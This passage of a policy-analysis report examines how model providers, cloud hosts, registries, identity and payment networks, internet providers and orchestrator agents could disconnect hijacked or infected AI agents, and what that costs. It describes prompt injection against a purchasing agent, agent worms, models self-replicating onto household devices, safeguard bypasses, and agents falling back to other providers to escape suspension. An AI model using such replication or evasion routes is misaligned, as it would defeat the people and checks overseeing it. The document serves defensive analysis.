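A clause about broken rules does not suit contagion well. The owner of a hijacked agent may have done nothing wrong, and the agent may pass on a hostile instruction without doing anything else forbidden, as some did in the AgentWorm experiments. Twilio, which sends texts and calls for other companies' software, has a clause better suited to this case because it does not require the customer to be at fault. According to ConductAtlas, Twilio may suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes that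 the customer's use is harming Twilio, its network or third parties.

The larger difficulty is that these companies deal with whole customer accounts rather than individual agents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement with the organisation that holds the account. OpenAI lets business customers build its models into their own applications and offer those to end users. xAI states in its agreement that it has no direct contract with a customer's end users, and that the customer is responsible for each of them.

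Suppose a software company runs purchasing agents for 500 shops through one account with an AI provider. If an attacker hijacks one of the agents, the provider can block that agent's responses one at a time, but suspending the account stops all 500 agents. Customers can sometimes attach a code for each end user to their requests, which would let the provider cut off a single end user, but the provider depends on the customer to assign the codes honestly. OpenAI's business agreement provides for separate organisation numbers for a customer's affiliates, which helps with a corporate group but not with 500 unrelated shops.

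Providers close accounts that attackers use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. Closing an account takes moments, so nearly all of that time went on identifying the accounts. The bans could not remove the group from any system it had already entered.

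OpenAI has acknowledged suspending some user accounts by mistake and said it was restoring them, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake*. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites reports that a whole company can lose access to Claude, and notes that Anthropic does not clearly promise a warning before every suspension. Providers can also withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

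### Agent platforms and cloud hosts

A company can usually disconnect agents most selectively through its own agent platform, as with the quarantine feature in Microsoft's Agent 365. The company owns the agents, so it needs nobody's consent, and the platform's registry records who is responsible for each one.

The platform can act only on agents it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model for six days after staff reported that the whole model family had been shut down.

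Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which many agents run. They can suspend a customer, and they can also give customers tools for isolating individual agents of their own. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes such tools in unusual detail.

The customer first records what each agent normally does. For a customer-support agent, that might be how many emails it sends and how often it looks up records across different customers. For a coding agent, it might be how often it changes code and which commands it runs. When an agent departs far enough from its usual pattern, software carries out three steps:

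1. It saves a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and unfinished operations.
2. It attaches a rule to the agent's role that denies every permission. In AWS, a role is the identity under which a program acts.
3. It notifies the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

AWS recommends that more than one person approve before a quarantined agent returns to service, and that customers test the whole procedure every quarter. It warns against waiting for a person to start the quarantine, which can leave an agent running for hours. It also warns against stopping the agent's program but leaving its credentials valid, because somebody can then restart the agent with the same identity and permissions.

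The guidance sets a target of isolating agents within minutes of detection, which would have been too slow for the smart-home experiment. Saving an agent's memory before removing its permissions also gives it more time to act. That order makes sense when investigators need the evidence and the agent's actions can be reversed. If the agent can make payments, removing its permission to pay before saving its memory would be safer.

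Comparing an agent with its own past behavior also has limits. A new agent has no past behavior to compare, and an infected agent can keep to its usual pattern while copying a hostile instruction into documents it would have written anyway.

Denying every permission in AWS does not affect accounts that the agent holds elsewhere, such as a login to a supplier's website. A determined customer can also move to another cloud provider. In August 2025 Amazon reported isolating cloud machines that a Russian state hacking group was using to steal access to Microsoft accounts. The group switched providers, and Amazon kept tracking it there with other companies' help.

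### Registries of tools and add-ons

A registry is a catalogue from which people or agents install software. Its operator can see each package and count the downloads, but usually cannot see what happens after installation. Withdrawing a package therefore protects future users but does not help those who have already installed it, as with the malicious skills on ClawHub.

GitHub runs the npm registry, which distributes JavaScript software and serves many coding agents, and it used this power against a real worm in September 2025. The worm stole developers' publishing keys and used them to insert itself into more packages. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. This was the kind of content filtering that Moore and colleagues simulated for Code-Red, and it did not stop a modified version of the worm from spreading through npm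 that November.

Registries also have milder options. After reviewing a report about content on its site, Hugging Face may lower the content's ranking, add a warning label or ask the person who posted it to cooperate in changing it, according to ConductAtlas. A lower ranking would slow an infection that relied on agents finding an add-on through search, but would do little if infected agents recommended the add-on by name.

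Some listings give the operator more control than others. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* cover apps and connectors that link its services to outside software, including through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. ChatGPT must contact the outside software each time someone uses such an app, so removing the app should immediately end its use in ChatGPT.

### Identity services

An identity service checks who is signing in and issues tokens that other services accept. Its operator can see which services an agent signs in to, but not what the agent does there. The operator can revoke as little as one token, and a single revocation can block an agent from many services if it uses the same sign-in for all of them. Salesforce and Google both used this power in August 2025, when they revoked Drift's tokens.

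Revoking a token does not always disconnect an agent immediately. Some services check with the issuer each time a program presents a token. Others accept the token until it expires, perhaps an hour later, so an agent can keep working after its token is revoked. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but make agents depend more on the issuer staying online.

Many agents sign in as their owners, so the identity service can't tell the two apart, and blocking the agent also locks out the owner. The owner can lose even more access when one company runs both the AI and the sign-in. According to ConductAtlas, Google may suspend a user's access to its generative AI for breaking its policies and, in severe cases, the user's whole Google Account. A small business could then lose its email, documents and every outside service it signs in to through Google.

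### Payment networks

Some payment firms, such as Mastercard with Agent Pay, have begun to distinguish agents from cardholders. Card networks already replace card numbers with tokens, which a bank can suspend without cancelling the card. If each agent has its own token, a bank can stop one agent from paying without affecting the cardholder or any other agents.

Payment operators have made much broader disconnections. When NPCI isolated the supplier C-Edge in 2024, about 300 banks lost service. A network that can recognise individual agents would give its operator a better option than doing nothing or disconnecting a whole supplier, because the operator could disconnect a single agent.

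Even then, stopping a card does not stop an agent that can pay another way. Gong contrasts regulated finance, where an agent cannot trade until a firm has opened an account and checked who is behind it, with decentralised finance, where programs on public blockchains replace banks and brokers. There, software can control an address and transact without a company approving an account, so Gong expects agents to experiment there first. The companies that issue the most widely used stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can still freeze the coins held at a particular address.

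### Why no hub sees the whole agent

The harness around the model sends text to the provider and gets text back. That text may contain the agent's instructions, the documents it has read and its reasons for choosing a supplier, but it need not contain the owner's name. If a software company built the agent, the provider may know only that company.

The provider also sees an agent's dealings only indirectly. If the model writes an instruction to buy 200 bearings, the harness places the order and reports the result. The provider has no direct way to check that the order went through or to verify the seller's identity.

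A payment network, by contrast, has to know who pays, who receives and how much to move the money. But it never receives the text that led up to the payment, so it can't tell whether a $4,000 payment to a new supplier was requested by the agent's owner or made because the agent followed instructions planted in a document.

Combining the two records would help, but the companies have no shared identifier for an agent. The provider has an account number, the payment network has a card token, and perhaps only the agent's owner or the company that built it knows that both belong to the same agent. Gong's proposed records of who authorised each action could supply the link, but they would also let more companies see a business's plans and suppliers. An alert containing only the agent's identifier and suspension time would reveal much less and would be enough for a payment network to hold the agent's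 next payment.

### A hijacked purchasing agent

Suppose that at 9:00 a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a catalogue in which an attacker has planted instructions to order parts from a fake supplier. By 10:00 the agent has placed that order on a marketplace, along with a genuine order for steel. A scheduled program will pay both suppliers at 17:00 without running the model. The agent's files contain a card token and a marketplace login, and the attacker has copied the login.

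At 10:00 the model provider recognises the hostile text and suspends the account. The agent stops planning, but almost everything it has already started continues. The attacker can also use the copied login from another computer, with a different model or without one.

| Who acts | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider suspends the account | New decisions by the agent | Login, card token, both orders, the 17:00 payments |
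| Cloud host's tools remove the agent's permissions | Its access to the manufacturer's cloud files and programs | The attacker's copy of the login, both orders |
| Identity service revokes the login | New orders by the agent or the attacker | Both existing orders, the card token |
| Payment network suspends the card token | Both 17:00 payments | The manufacturer's debt for the steel |
| Marketplace cancels the fake order | The fake supplier's claim to be paid | The steel order, which somebody else must now pay |

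The model provider may be the first to notice, but cutting off the model alone is another form of the mistake AWS warns against, because the agent stops while its credentials stay valid. It also disables the only program that had information about both orders. Before 10:00 the owner could have told the agent to cancel the fake order, but afterwards a person has to find the order and work out which of the two is genuine.

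The most urgent steps are to cut off the login and the card token, and the provider can do neither. It probably does not know which marketplace or bank the manufacturer uses. It can warn its own customer, but if that customer is a software company, that company must then pass the warning to the manufacturer. Everyone has seven hours to act in this example, but they would have no time if the agent paid when it placed the order.

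The payment network's cut stops both payments, with the side effect of leaving the steel supplier unpaid, as when CHIPS deleted every payment of a failed bank. Escrow would prevent this if the marketplace had set it up before the attack.

### Agents that switch models

To protect against outages, developers often set up an agent to send its requests to a second model provider if the first one fails. But the harness may handle a suspension the same way, so the agent resumes on a different model within seconds, with its memory, logins and any hostile instructions intact.

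This lowers every provider's coverage. Suppose infected agents can each use any of three providers, and each provider independently recognises and cuts off 90% of them. The chance that all three cut off a given agent is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so 27% of infected agents keep running. In the earlier example of a fast spread, even 2% was too many to miss. If the first provider to recognise an agent could alert the others, coverage would rise instead, because only one of the three would need to recognise it.

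Switching models may also make an infection spread faster or more slowly. AgentWorm worked about twice as often on some models as on others, so an agent that loses access to a resistant model might fall back to a more vulnerable one.

An agent is easy to move because only its text files have to move, while the model can stay where it is. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that small text files, of around 50 kilobytes, define an OpenClaw agent's instructions and personality. Even a small model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) takes up about 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, or 90,000 times as much. Companies can watch for somebody copying a huge model file out of a data centre, but 50 kilobytes of text looks like an ordinary email.

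An agent that copies itself in this way still needs somebody's model to run on. As long as only a few companies offer models good enough for long, complicated tasks, those companies could together deny the agent access to them. Denying access becomes less useful as the models anyone can download improve.

### Downloaded models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Many people do so for good reasons, such as keeping private data on their own machines. No provider can then see the text or stop the model from answering. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts open-weight models with the largest commercial ones, which have to run in data centres where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

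A company may still be able to disconnect an agent that runs on a downloadable model. The best open-weight models are large, and most people who use them rent computers to run them. The cloud host can suspend these customers, although it may not be able to see the text the model processes. If a smaller model runs on an office computer, the office controls it. The hardest case is a model on a stolen or hijacked machine, whose owner does not know it is there.

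Agents on private computers also need other services to do much in the world. Marketplaces can refuse their orders, banks can refuse their payments, and registries can refuse them add-ons. These refusals limit the damage, but the agent keeps running and can try another service. Similarly, removing a published model from a download site doesn't affect copies people have already made.

A developer can keep control of a model by never publishing its parameters. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters on how this would affect the risk from destructive worms, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They asked respondents to assume that AI could help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful attacks that such worms need. The median respondent in each group expected less risk if companies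 offered the model only through their own services, with safeguards, than if they published it without safeguards.

The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and they disagreed widely about the size of the effect. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. A second policy, giving trusted defenders the model four months before publication, also appeared to reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Some argued that eventually publishing the model would undo much of the benefit.

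### Malware that carries its own model

A worm could carry a model and run it on the machines it infects, so it would not need an account with a model provider. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in closed test networks, but nobody has shown such a worm spreading on the public internet.

A commercial model might help start an agent that none of these companies could reach. Euronews (2026) reported on tests in which AI systems tried to install model files on a new server. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests with Qwen, an open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Anthropic or OpenAI could notice such an attempt and cut it off in progress, but neither could disconnect Qwen once it was running on the new server.

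In June 2026 a research team described a more complete prototype of an AI computer worm. The team built it inside an isolated virtual network using a freely available model, whose name it withheld, according to Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Earlier worms followed fixed instructions, so repairing the flaw they relied on would stop them. This one examined each machine to choose a way in, and it ran its model on machines it had already taken over.

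The test network included Windows and Linux computers and smaller connected devices. The worm infected 73.8% of the network and spread copies across 61.8%, according to the consultancy Eraneos. David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who did not take part in the research, told Mogensen the work was a "wake-up call", but added that defenders can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses.

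The percentages are weak evidence of how far the worm would spread in other networks. Eraneos notes that the researchers had planted known weaknesses in the network and that the worm found no new ones. A well-maintained network would offer it fewer ways in, but most real networks are less well maintained, and the planted weaknesses were of a common kind.

In October 2026 two Anthropic researchers warned that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have "no centralized point to shut off". They base the warning on several separate experiments:

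- Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, set up the software needed to run another small model on eight of nine types of hardware.
- The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for it.
- In a network of eight simulated devices, a much larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed every step of the copying and reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but could not string them together.

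Models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at setting up a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. OpenAI's test agents had benefited similarly from each other's notes. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, made no measurable difference.

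Critics objected that none of this was self-replication. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target devices required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged the missing password and called the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

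A further limitation, more important for the power to disconnect, is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm, so the experiment did not demonstrate the lack of a central switch that makes the warning serious. That would require a model to direct the copying from the same cheap devices it was spreading to.

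Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Other obstacles would remain, including speed. The 26-billion-parameter model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per second on the TV boxes, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, a 500-token plan would take more than 20 minutes.

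The other obstacle is breaking into machines. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main bottleneck for a highly destructive worm is finding an attack that works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives extensive control of the machine. They judge this to be much harder than every other step, often by a factor of ten or more. On this view, a model's ability to copy itself adds less to the danger than its ability to find new flaws. The median expert in their survey expected AI to provide enough help with finding such an attack in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved so much at these attacks in 2026.

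Badly protected household devices are an exception, because an attacker may not need a new flaw to get into them. The Mirai malware has spread among such devices for years without a language model. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems.

### What internet providers could still do

A worm on household devices has to use somebody's internet connection, so the internet provider is the hub best placed to act. Red Code suggests that network operators watch for unusually large file transfers and for household devices that compute heavily for long periods, and quarantine the devices they find. The transfer of a model file of several gigabytes is much easier to notice than the transfer of Mirai, which is tiny.

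Such a worm would also be slow. Red Code estimates that preparing a device took 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would grow from one to a thousand in just under twelve days. The Code-Red worm spread far more widely in less than a day.

The trial by Çetin and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether quarantine could keep up. Suppose AI infections lasted as long as the median Mirai infection did there, 26 hours with quarantine and 66 without, and each infected device needed 28–51 hours to infect another. The formula for the reproduction number then gives these results:

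| Share of infected devices quarantined | R if each new infection takes 51 hours | R if it takes 28 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Internet providers would have to quarantine at least 38% of infected devices at the slower speed and 95% at the faster one. At the speed of the larger model, the spread would die out without any quarantine. These figures are optimistic because some infections last far longer than the median, and restarting a device usually removes Mirai but might not remove a worm that had saved its model to storage. But they are also pessimistic, since a quarantined device stops infecting strangers' devices as soon as the provider restricts it, before anyone has cleaned it.

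Coverage in that trial was only around 10%, a level at which quarantine would barely slow the worm.

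## What does disconnection cost, and can the hub itself become the point of failure?

Most of the agents a hub disconnects may be healthy, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when few agents are compromised. Disconnecting them all is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the mistaken disconnections cause. A hub can also fail and take every participant offline at once, as Amazon's cloud business and the internet company Cloudflare did in late 2025.

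### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a hub serves 1,000,000 agents, of which 100 are compromised. Its detector catches 99% of the compromised agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agents | 99 | 1 |
| Healthy agents | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only about 9% of the flagged agents are compromised. Call H the average harm that the operator avoids by disconnecting a compromised agent, and C the average cost of disconnecting a healthy one. Disconnecting every flagged agent is worthwhile when 99H is greater than 1,000C, or roughly

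H > 10C

If an operator wrongly disconnects about ten purchasing agents for every compromised one, and each loses $100 of work, the operator has to avoid about $1,000 of harm per compromised agent to break even. More generally, if a share p of flagged agents are compromised and each wrongful disconnection costs C, the harm avoided per compromised agent, H, has to exceed C(1 − p)/p.

A larger share of the same detector's alarms are correct as a failure spreads. With 10,000 compromised agents, it flags 9,900 of them and 990 healthy ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct and H needs to be only a tenth of C. But an operator who waits for this improvement lets the failure reach another 9,900 agents.

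Contagion also raises H, because disconnecting one agent early can protect others. Suppose each compromised agent does $300 of harm, which is too little to justify disconnection in the first example. If one such agent would also have compromised four healthy agents, disconnecting it first avoids $1,500 of harm. This total includes only agents that the disconnection keeps healthy. If another compromised agent would have compromised the same four anyway, the operator avoids only the first $300.

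A second check can make disconnection worthwhile at a lower H. If reviewers confirm 90% of the compromised agents and wrongly confirm 5% of the healthy ones, 89 compromised and 50 healthy agents remain flagged, and H has to exceed only 0.56C. The reviewers need evidence that the detector did not use, or they may repeat its mistakes. Flagged agents can also keep spreading the failure during the review.

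The operator's own costs can differ from these totals. DTCC and Anthropic both disclaim liability for participants' losses, so a company in their position might disconnect participants too readily. Internet providers have the opposite incentive, since they pay for the help-desk calls while other people get much of the benefit.

### Removing one power instead of all of them

A partial measure can be worthwhile when full disconnection is not. The next example, which uses invented dollar amounts, compares disconnecting all the flagged agents with removing only their power to spend money.

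| | Disconnect completely | Remove only the power to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided per compromised agent | $600 | $500 |
| Cost per healthy agent | $100 | $10 |
| Total harm avoided | $59,400 | $49,500 |
| Total cost of mistakes | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Net result | Loss of $40,600 | Gain of $39,500 |

Removing agents' power to spend prevents most of the harm and costs little for healthy agents, which can keep comparing suppliers while someone checks them. Disconnecting the agents completely would prevent another $100 of harm per compromised agent but cost another $90 per healthy one. With ten times as many healthy agents as compromised ones, the operator should wait for more evidence before disconnecting them.

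The operator has to remove the power that the failure depends on. Blocking shell commands barely slowed the AgentWorm infection, so stopping flagged agents from contacting anyone new might work better against a similar failure.

Anthropic uses a partial measure with Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests for signs of dangerous hacking. If they block one, the weaker model Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because a false alarm only somewhat lowers the quality of the answer, Anthropic can block many requests that are probably harmless.

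Switching an agent to a weaker model can still noticeably reduce quality. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) reports that one in five Fable runs on the coding test Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus after a safety refusal. Fable beat Opus by only 1.6 points on that test, compared with 10.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, and Hua attributes the smaller lead largely to the fallbacks. Switching models also works better against a dangerous ability than against an infection, because an infection would remain in the agent's memory.

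### Withdrawing a whole model

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. It also withdrew Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to a few trusted security partners. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Amazon's report set off a scramble inside the White House, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

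On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people". *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

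The withdrawal shows what can happen when a model disappears without warning, although the order behind it had nothing to do with contagion among agents. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute. The requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m. and returned an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day but kept Anthropic's other models available.

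Some businesses had software that automatically switched their agents to another model. Cosmic, which sells a system for managing website content, moved its customers' agents from Fable to Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026) claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that this caused "zero downtime". The post is also an advertisement for Cosmic, but the claim is plausible because the switch only required changing which model the agents called.

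Hua measured how Fable's withdrawal affected 297 software developers who had used it during its first three days. Anthropic's coding assistant can record which model helped with a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Hua used these records to follow the developers before, during and after the withdrawal.

| | Before Fable's release | First three days of Fable | During the withdrawal | Two weeks after its return |
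|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-labelled pull requests that named Fable | None | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| Pull requests per developer per day | 4.8 | Not given | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The developers stopped using Fable within a day, and about three-quarters of their labelled pull requests during the withdrawal named Opus 4.8. They did not measurably slow down. Compared with 8,908 developers who used Opus and never Fable, their chance of getting a change accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable. The plausible range ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero.

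These measures could easily miss a loss of quality. In a sample of the changes, the developers themselves accepted 95%, often within half an hour, so acceptance does not show that the code was good. More than 90% of changes already succeeded before Fable arrived, which left little room for improvement. The daily counts also have no reliable comparison group, because Hua chose the 297 developers because they were active in those three days.

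The withdrawal was also unusually easy to cope with, because a good substitute was available from the same company and nobody had had time to build much that only Fable could run. But dependence was growing quickly. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers business software that reaches AI models through Vercel's service, Fable received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 within four days of its release. Losing a model after a year of use, or every model from one provider, could be much more disruptive.

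The benefit of the withdrawal is harder to judge. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. If that is right, users who moved to Opus kept the ability that prompted the order. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published its account. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the order is also unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

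On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls ended on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so outsiders cannot apply the calculation above to this classifier.

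Many users did not go back to Fable. They may have found Opus good enough, but Anthropic had also limited how much Fable many subscribers could use, and Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus unless customers switched them. An operator that lets participants reconnect should not assume that the network will return to its earlier state.

Some users may leave for models that no provider can withdraw. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, suggested that the order could boost downloadable models, including Chinese ones. On Vercel's service, such models processed 11% of text in April and 29% in June. That growth began before the withdrawal, and a popular new Chinese model arrived in mid-June, so the order's effect is unclear. If users did switch, providers would find it harder to stop a later failure.

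Withdrawing a whole model makes most sense when the model itself is faulty and its substitutes do not share the fault. It is a poor way to stop an infection, because software like Cosmic's would move an infected agent and its memory to a new model, while healthy agents on the old model would lose service needlessly.

### When the hub breaks down

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud host, started an outage that lasted about fifteen hours. AWS used automatic software to manage the addresses that programs use to find its database service, DynamoDB. A hidden timing flaw in that software left programs unable to find the database, according to InfoQ (2025).

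The failure then spread through AWS because other services depended on the database. Customers had trouble starting new machines and running Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that database errors began just before midnight Pacific time and ended at 2:40 a.m., but that connection errors in another service continued until the afternoon. The outage affected Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian, among others, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

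An outage like this can disable quarantine tools as well as agents. If a company's containment software had run on Lambda in the affected region, it might not have started. Agents hosted elsewhere would have kept running, and nobody could have disconnected them. A company can reduce this risk by running its containment software on a different host from its agents.

Cloudflare carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites. Its outage on 18 November 2025 began in a component much like the detector in the first example. The component scores each request to tell human visitors from bots. ThousandEyes traces the failure to a change in database permissions that made the component's configuration file too large. The file listed more than 200 characteristics for judging requests instead of the usual 60, and the software that loaded it crashed.

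Websites then returned errors to people as well as bots. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the outage lasted about five and a half hours. If a hub's detector failed in the same way and stopped a million agents for that long, they would lose 5.5 million hours of service. If the operator disconnected the 1,000 healthy agents in the earlier example for a day, they would lose 24,000 hours. The agents would lose as much service in one outage as in about 230 such rounds of false alarms.

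A hub can limit this danger by choosing in advance what happens when its detector fails. It could let agents keep reading and searching unchecked, but hold their payments until the detector works again. An attacker might then try to crash the detector, so the hub should leave open only actions whose misuse it can tolerate.

### Coordinators inside teams of agents

Teams of agents can also have a central point, usually an orchestrator agent that plans a job and assigns parts of it to others. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such teams resisted harmful requests better than a single agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

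The experiments used four sets of tasks. RedCode contains requests to run harmful code, SafeArena contains requests to do harmful things on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm contains requests to misuse tools. Agent Security Bench (ASB) contains ordinary requests with a hostile instruction hidden inside. The table shows how often each system fully completed the harmful task, so lower is better. Magentic, LangGraph and Swarm are software for building teams of agents.

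| | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 63% | 82% | 46% | 57% |
| Magentic, with orchestrator | 84% | 93% | 34% | 29% |
| LangGraph, with orchestrator | 53% | 76% | 17% | 19% |
| LangGraph, without orchestrator | 25% | 84% | 18% | 28% |
| Swarm, without orchestrator | 73% | 99% | 16% | 66% |

Having an orchestrator didn't consistently make teams safer or more dangerous. The fairest comparison is between the two LangGraph teams, which used the same software. The team with an orchestrator did slightly better on SafeArena, better on two other sets of tasks, and much worse on RedCode. A low score can also reflect incompetence. On RedCode, the LangGraph team without an orchestrator refused only about 35% of the tasks and tried but failed at another 41%.

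A central agent helps when its refusal ends the task. On AgentHarm, where the requests were openly harmful, LangGraph's orchestrator stopped 79% of tasks before any other agent started work. In Magentic, however, the software had no instruction to halt when the planner failed to produce a plan, so it called the other agents anyway. They refused in 52% of cases, but the system should not have to rely on them after a central refusal.

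Magentic's orchestrator also split jobs into tiny steps such as "click button", which hid the purpose from the agent that carried them out. In 66% of its SafeArena runs, no agent objected. Hub operators face a similar problem because each sees only part of an agent's work.

These experiments did not involve a failure spreading from agent to agent, and newer models may refuse more often. They also provide little evidence about a hijacked orchestrator, and Peigné and colleagues did not attack the manager in their simulated laboratory either.

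### An intruder with the off switch

Someone who broke into a hub could use its power to disconnect healthy participants. The intruder might cut off a competitor's agents during a sale, or the agents that look for intruders. The intruder could also reconnect infected agents or add them to a list that the detector ignores, which could be harder to notice.

NPCI and Salesforce themselves chose to disconnect, so their cases do not show how much damage an intruder could do with the same power. The July incident at OpenAI comes closer to showing this, because OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool meant to monitor them. Such credentials could let an intruder hide an attack from the people who would otherwise stop it.

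An attacker may be able to get a rival's agents suspended without breaking in. If a provider suspends every account in which it finds a known hostile text, the attacker only has to email that text to the rival's agents. The provider could avoid this by checking whether an agent obeyed the text or merely received it, but that check takes longer.

A limit on how fast anyone can disconnect participants would reduce the damage. If one employee's credentials could disconnect at most 1,000 agents per hour, a thief would need nearly six weeks to disconnect a million. But the limit would also slow the operator in a real emergency. In the earlier example of a failure that doubled every ten minutes, 4,096 agents were affected after two hours, and the employee could have disconnected only 2,000 of them by then. The limit could be looser for milder steps such as holding payments, which are easier to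 undo.

### Fewer connections and one place to act

Despite these dangers, a hub makes agents much easier to watch. If 1,000 agents can all contact each other directly, there are 499,500 possible links. If they communicate only through a hub, there are 1,000, one for each agent. The hub can see messages between any two agents, and it can isolate an agent by closing one link.

A hub can also act on behalf of participants who do not know they are in danger. If Salesforce and Salesloft had not revoked the Drift chatbot's tokens centrally, each customer would have had to learn of the theft, then find and revoke its own tokens, and slow customers would have stayed exposed. In the simulations of the Code-Red worm, filtering by 40 large internet providers also worked better than filtering by thousands of smaller networks.

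The June withdrawal shows that one company can cut off every user of a system within hours. Anthropic ended everyone's access to Fable in less than five hours, including the time it needed to decide how to comply.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats infrastructure concentration and supervisors' ability to see what agents do as separate influences on a market's stability. A hub increases both, so it can make small failures easier to contain while making a failure of the hub itself more damaging. Gong's model is conceptual and does not estimate which effect is larger. That probably depends on how much traffic passes through the hub. A hub that agents can easily bypass offers less control but still carries the risk of an outage.

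### When a backup helps

A backup is most useful when the main provider fails and the backup does not rely on the part that failed. On 16 July 2026, a fault at a model provider caused errors for Copilot users who had chosen Fable. The error rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at about 31%. Users could avoid the problem by choosing another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

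If two providers are each down 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year instead of more than three and a half days. But two AI companies may rely on the same supplier. Cloudflare's outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a business that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

The right backup also depends on why the agent lost service.

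| Why the agent lost service | Another model from the same provider | A model from another provider |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withdrew one model | Works | Works |
| The provider has a general outage | Fails | Works unless both rely on the broken part |
| The provider suspended a healthy agent's account by mistake | Fails | Works |
| The provider suspended an infected agent's account | Fails | Lets the infection continue |

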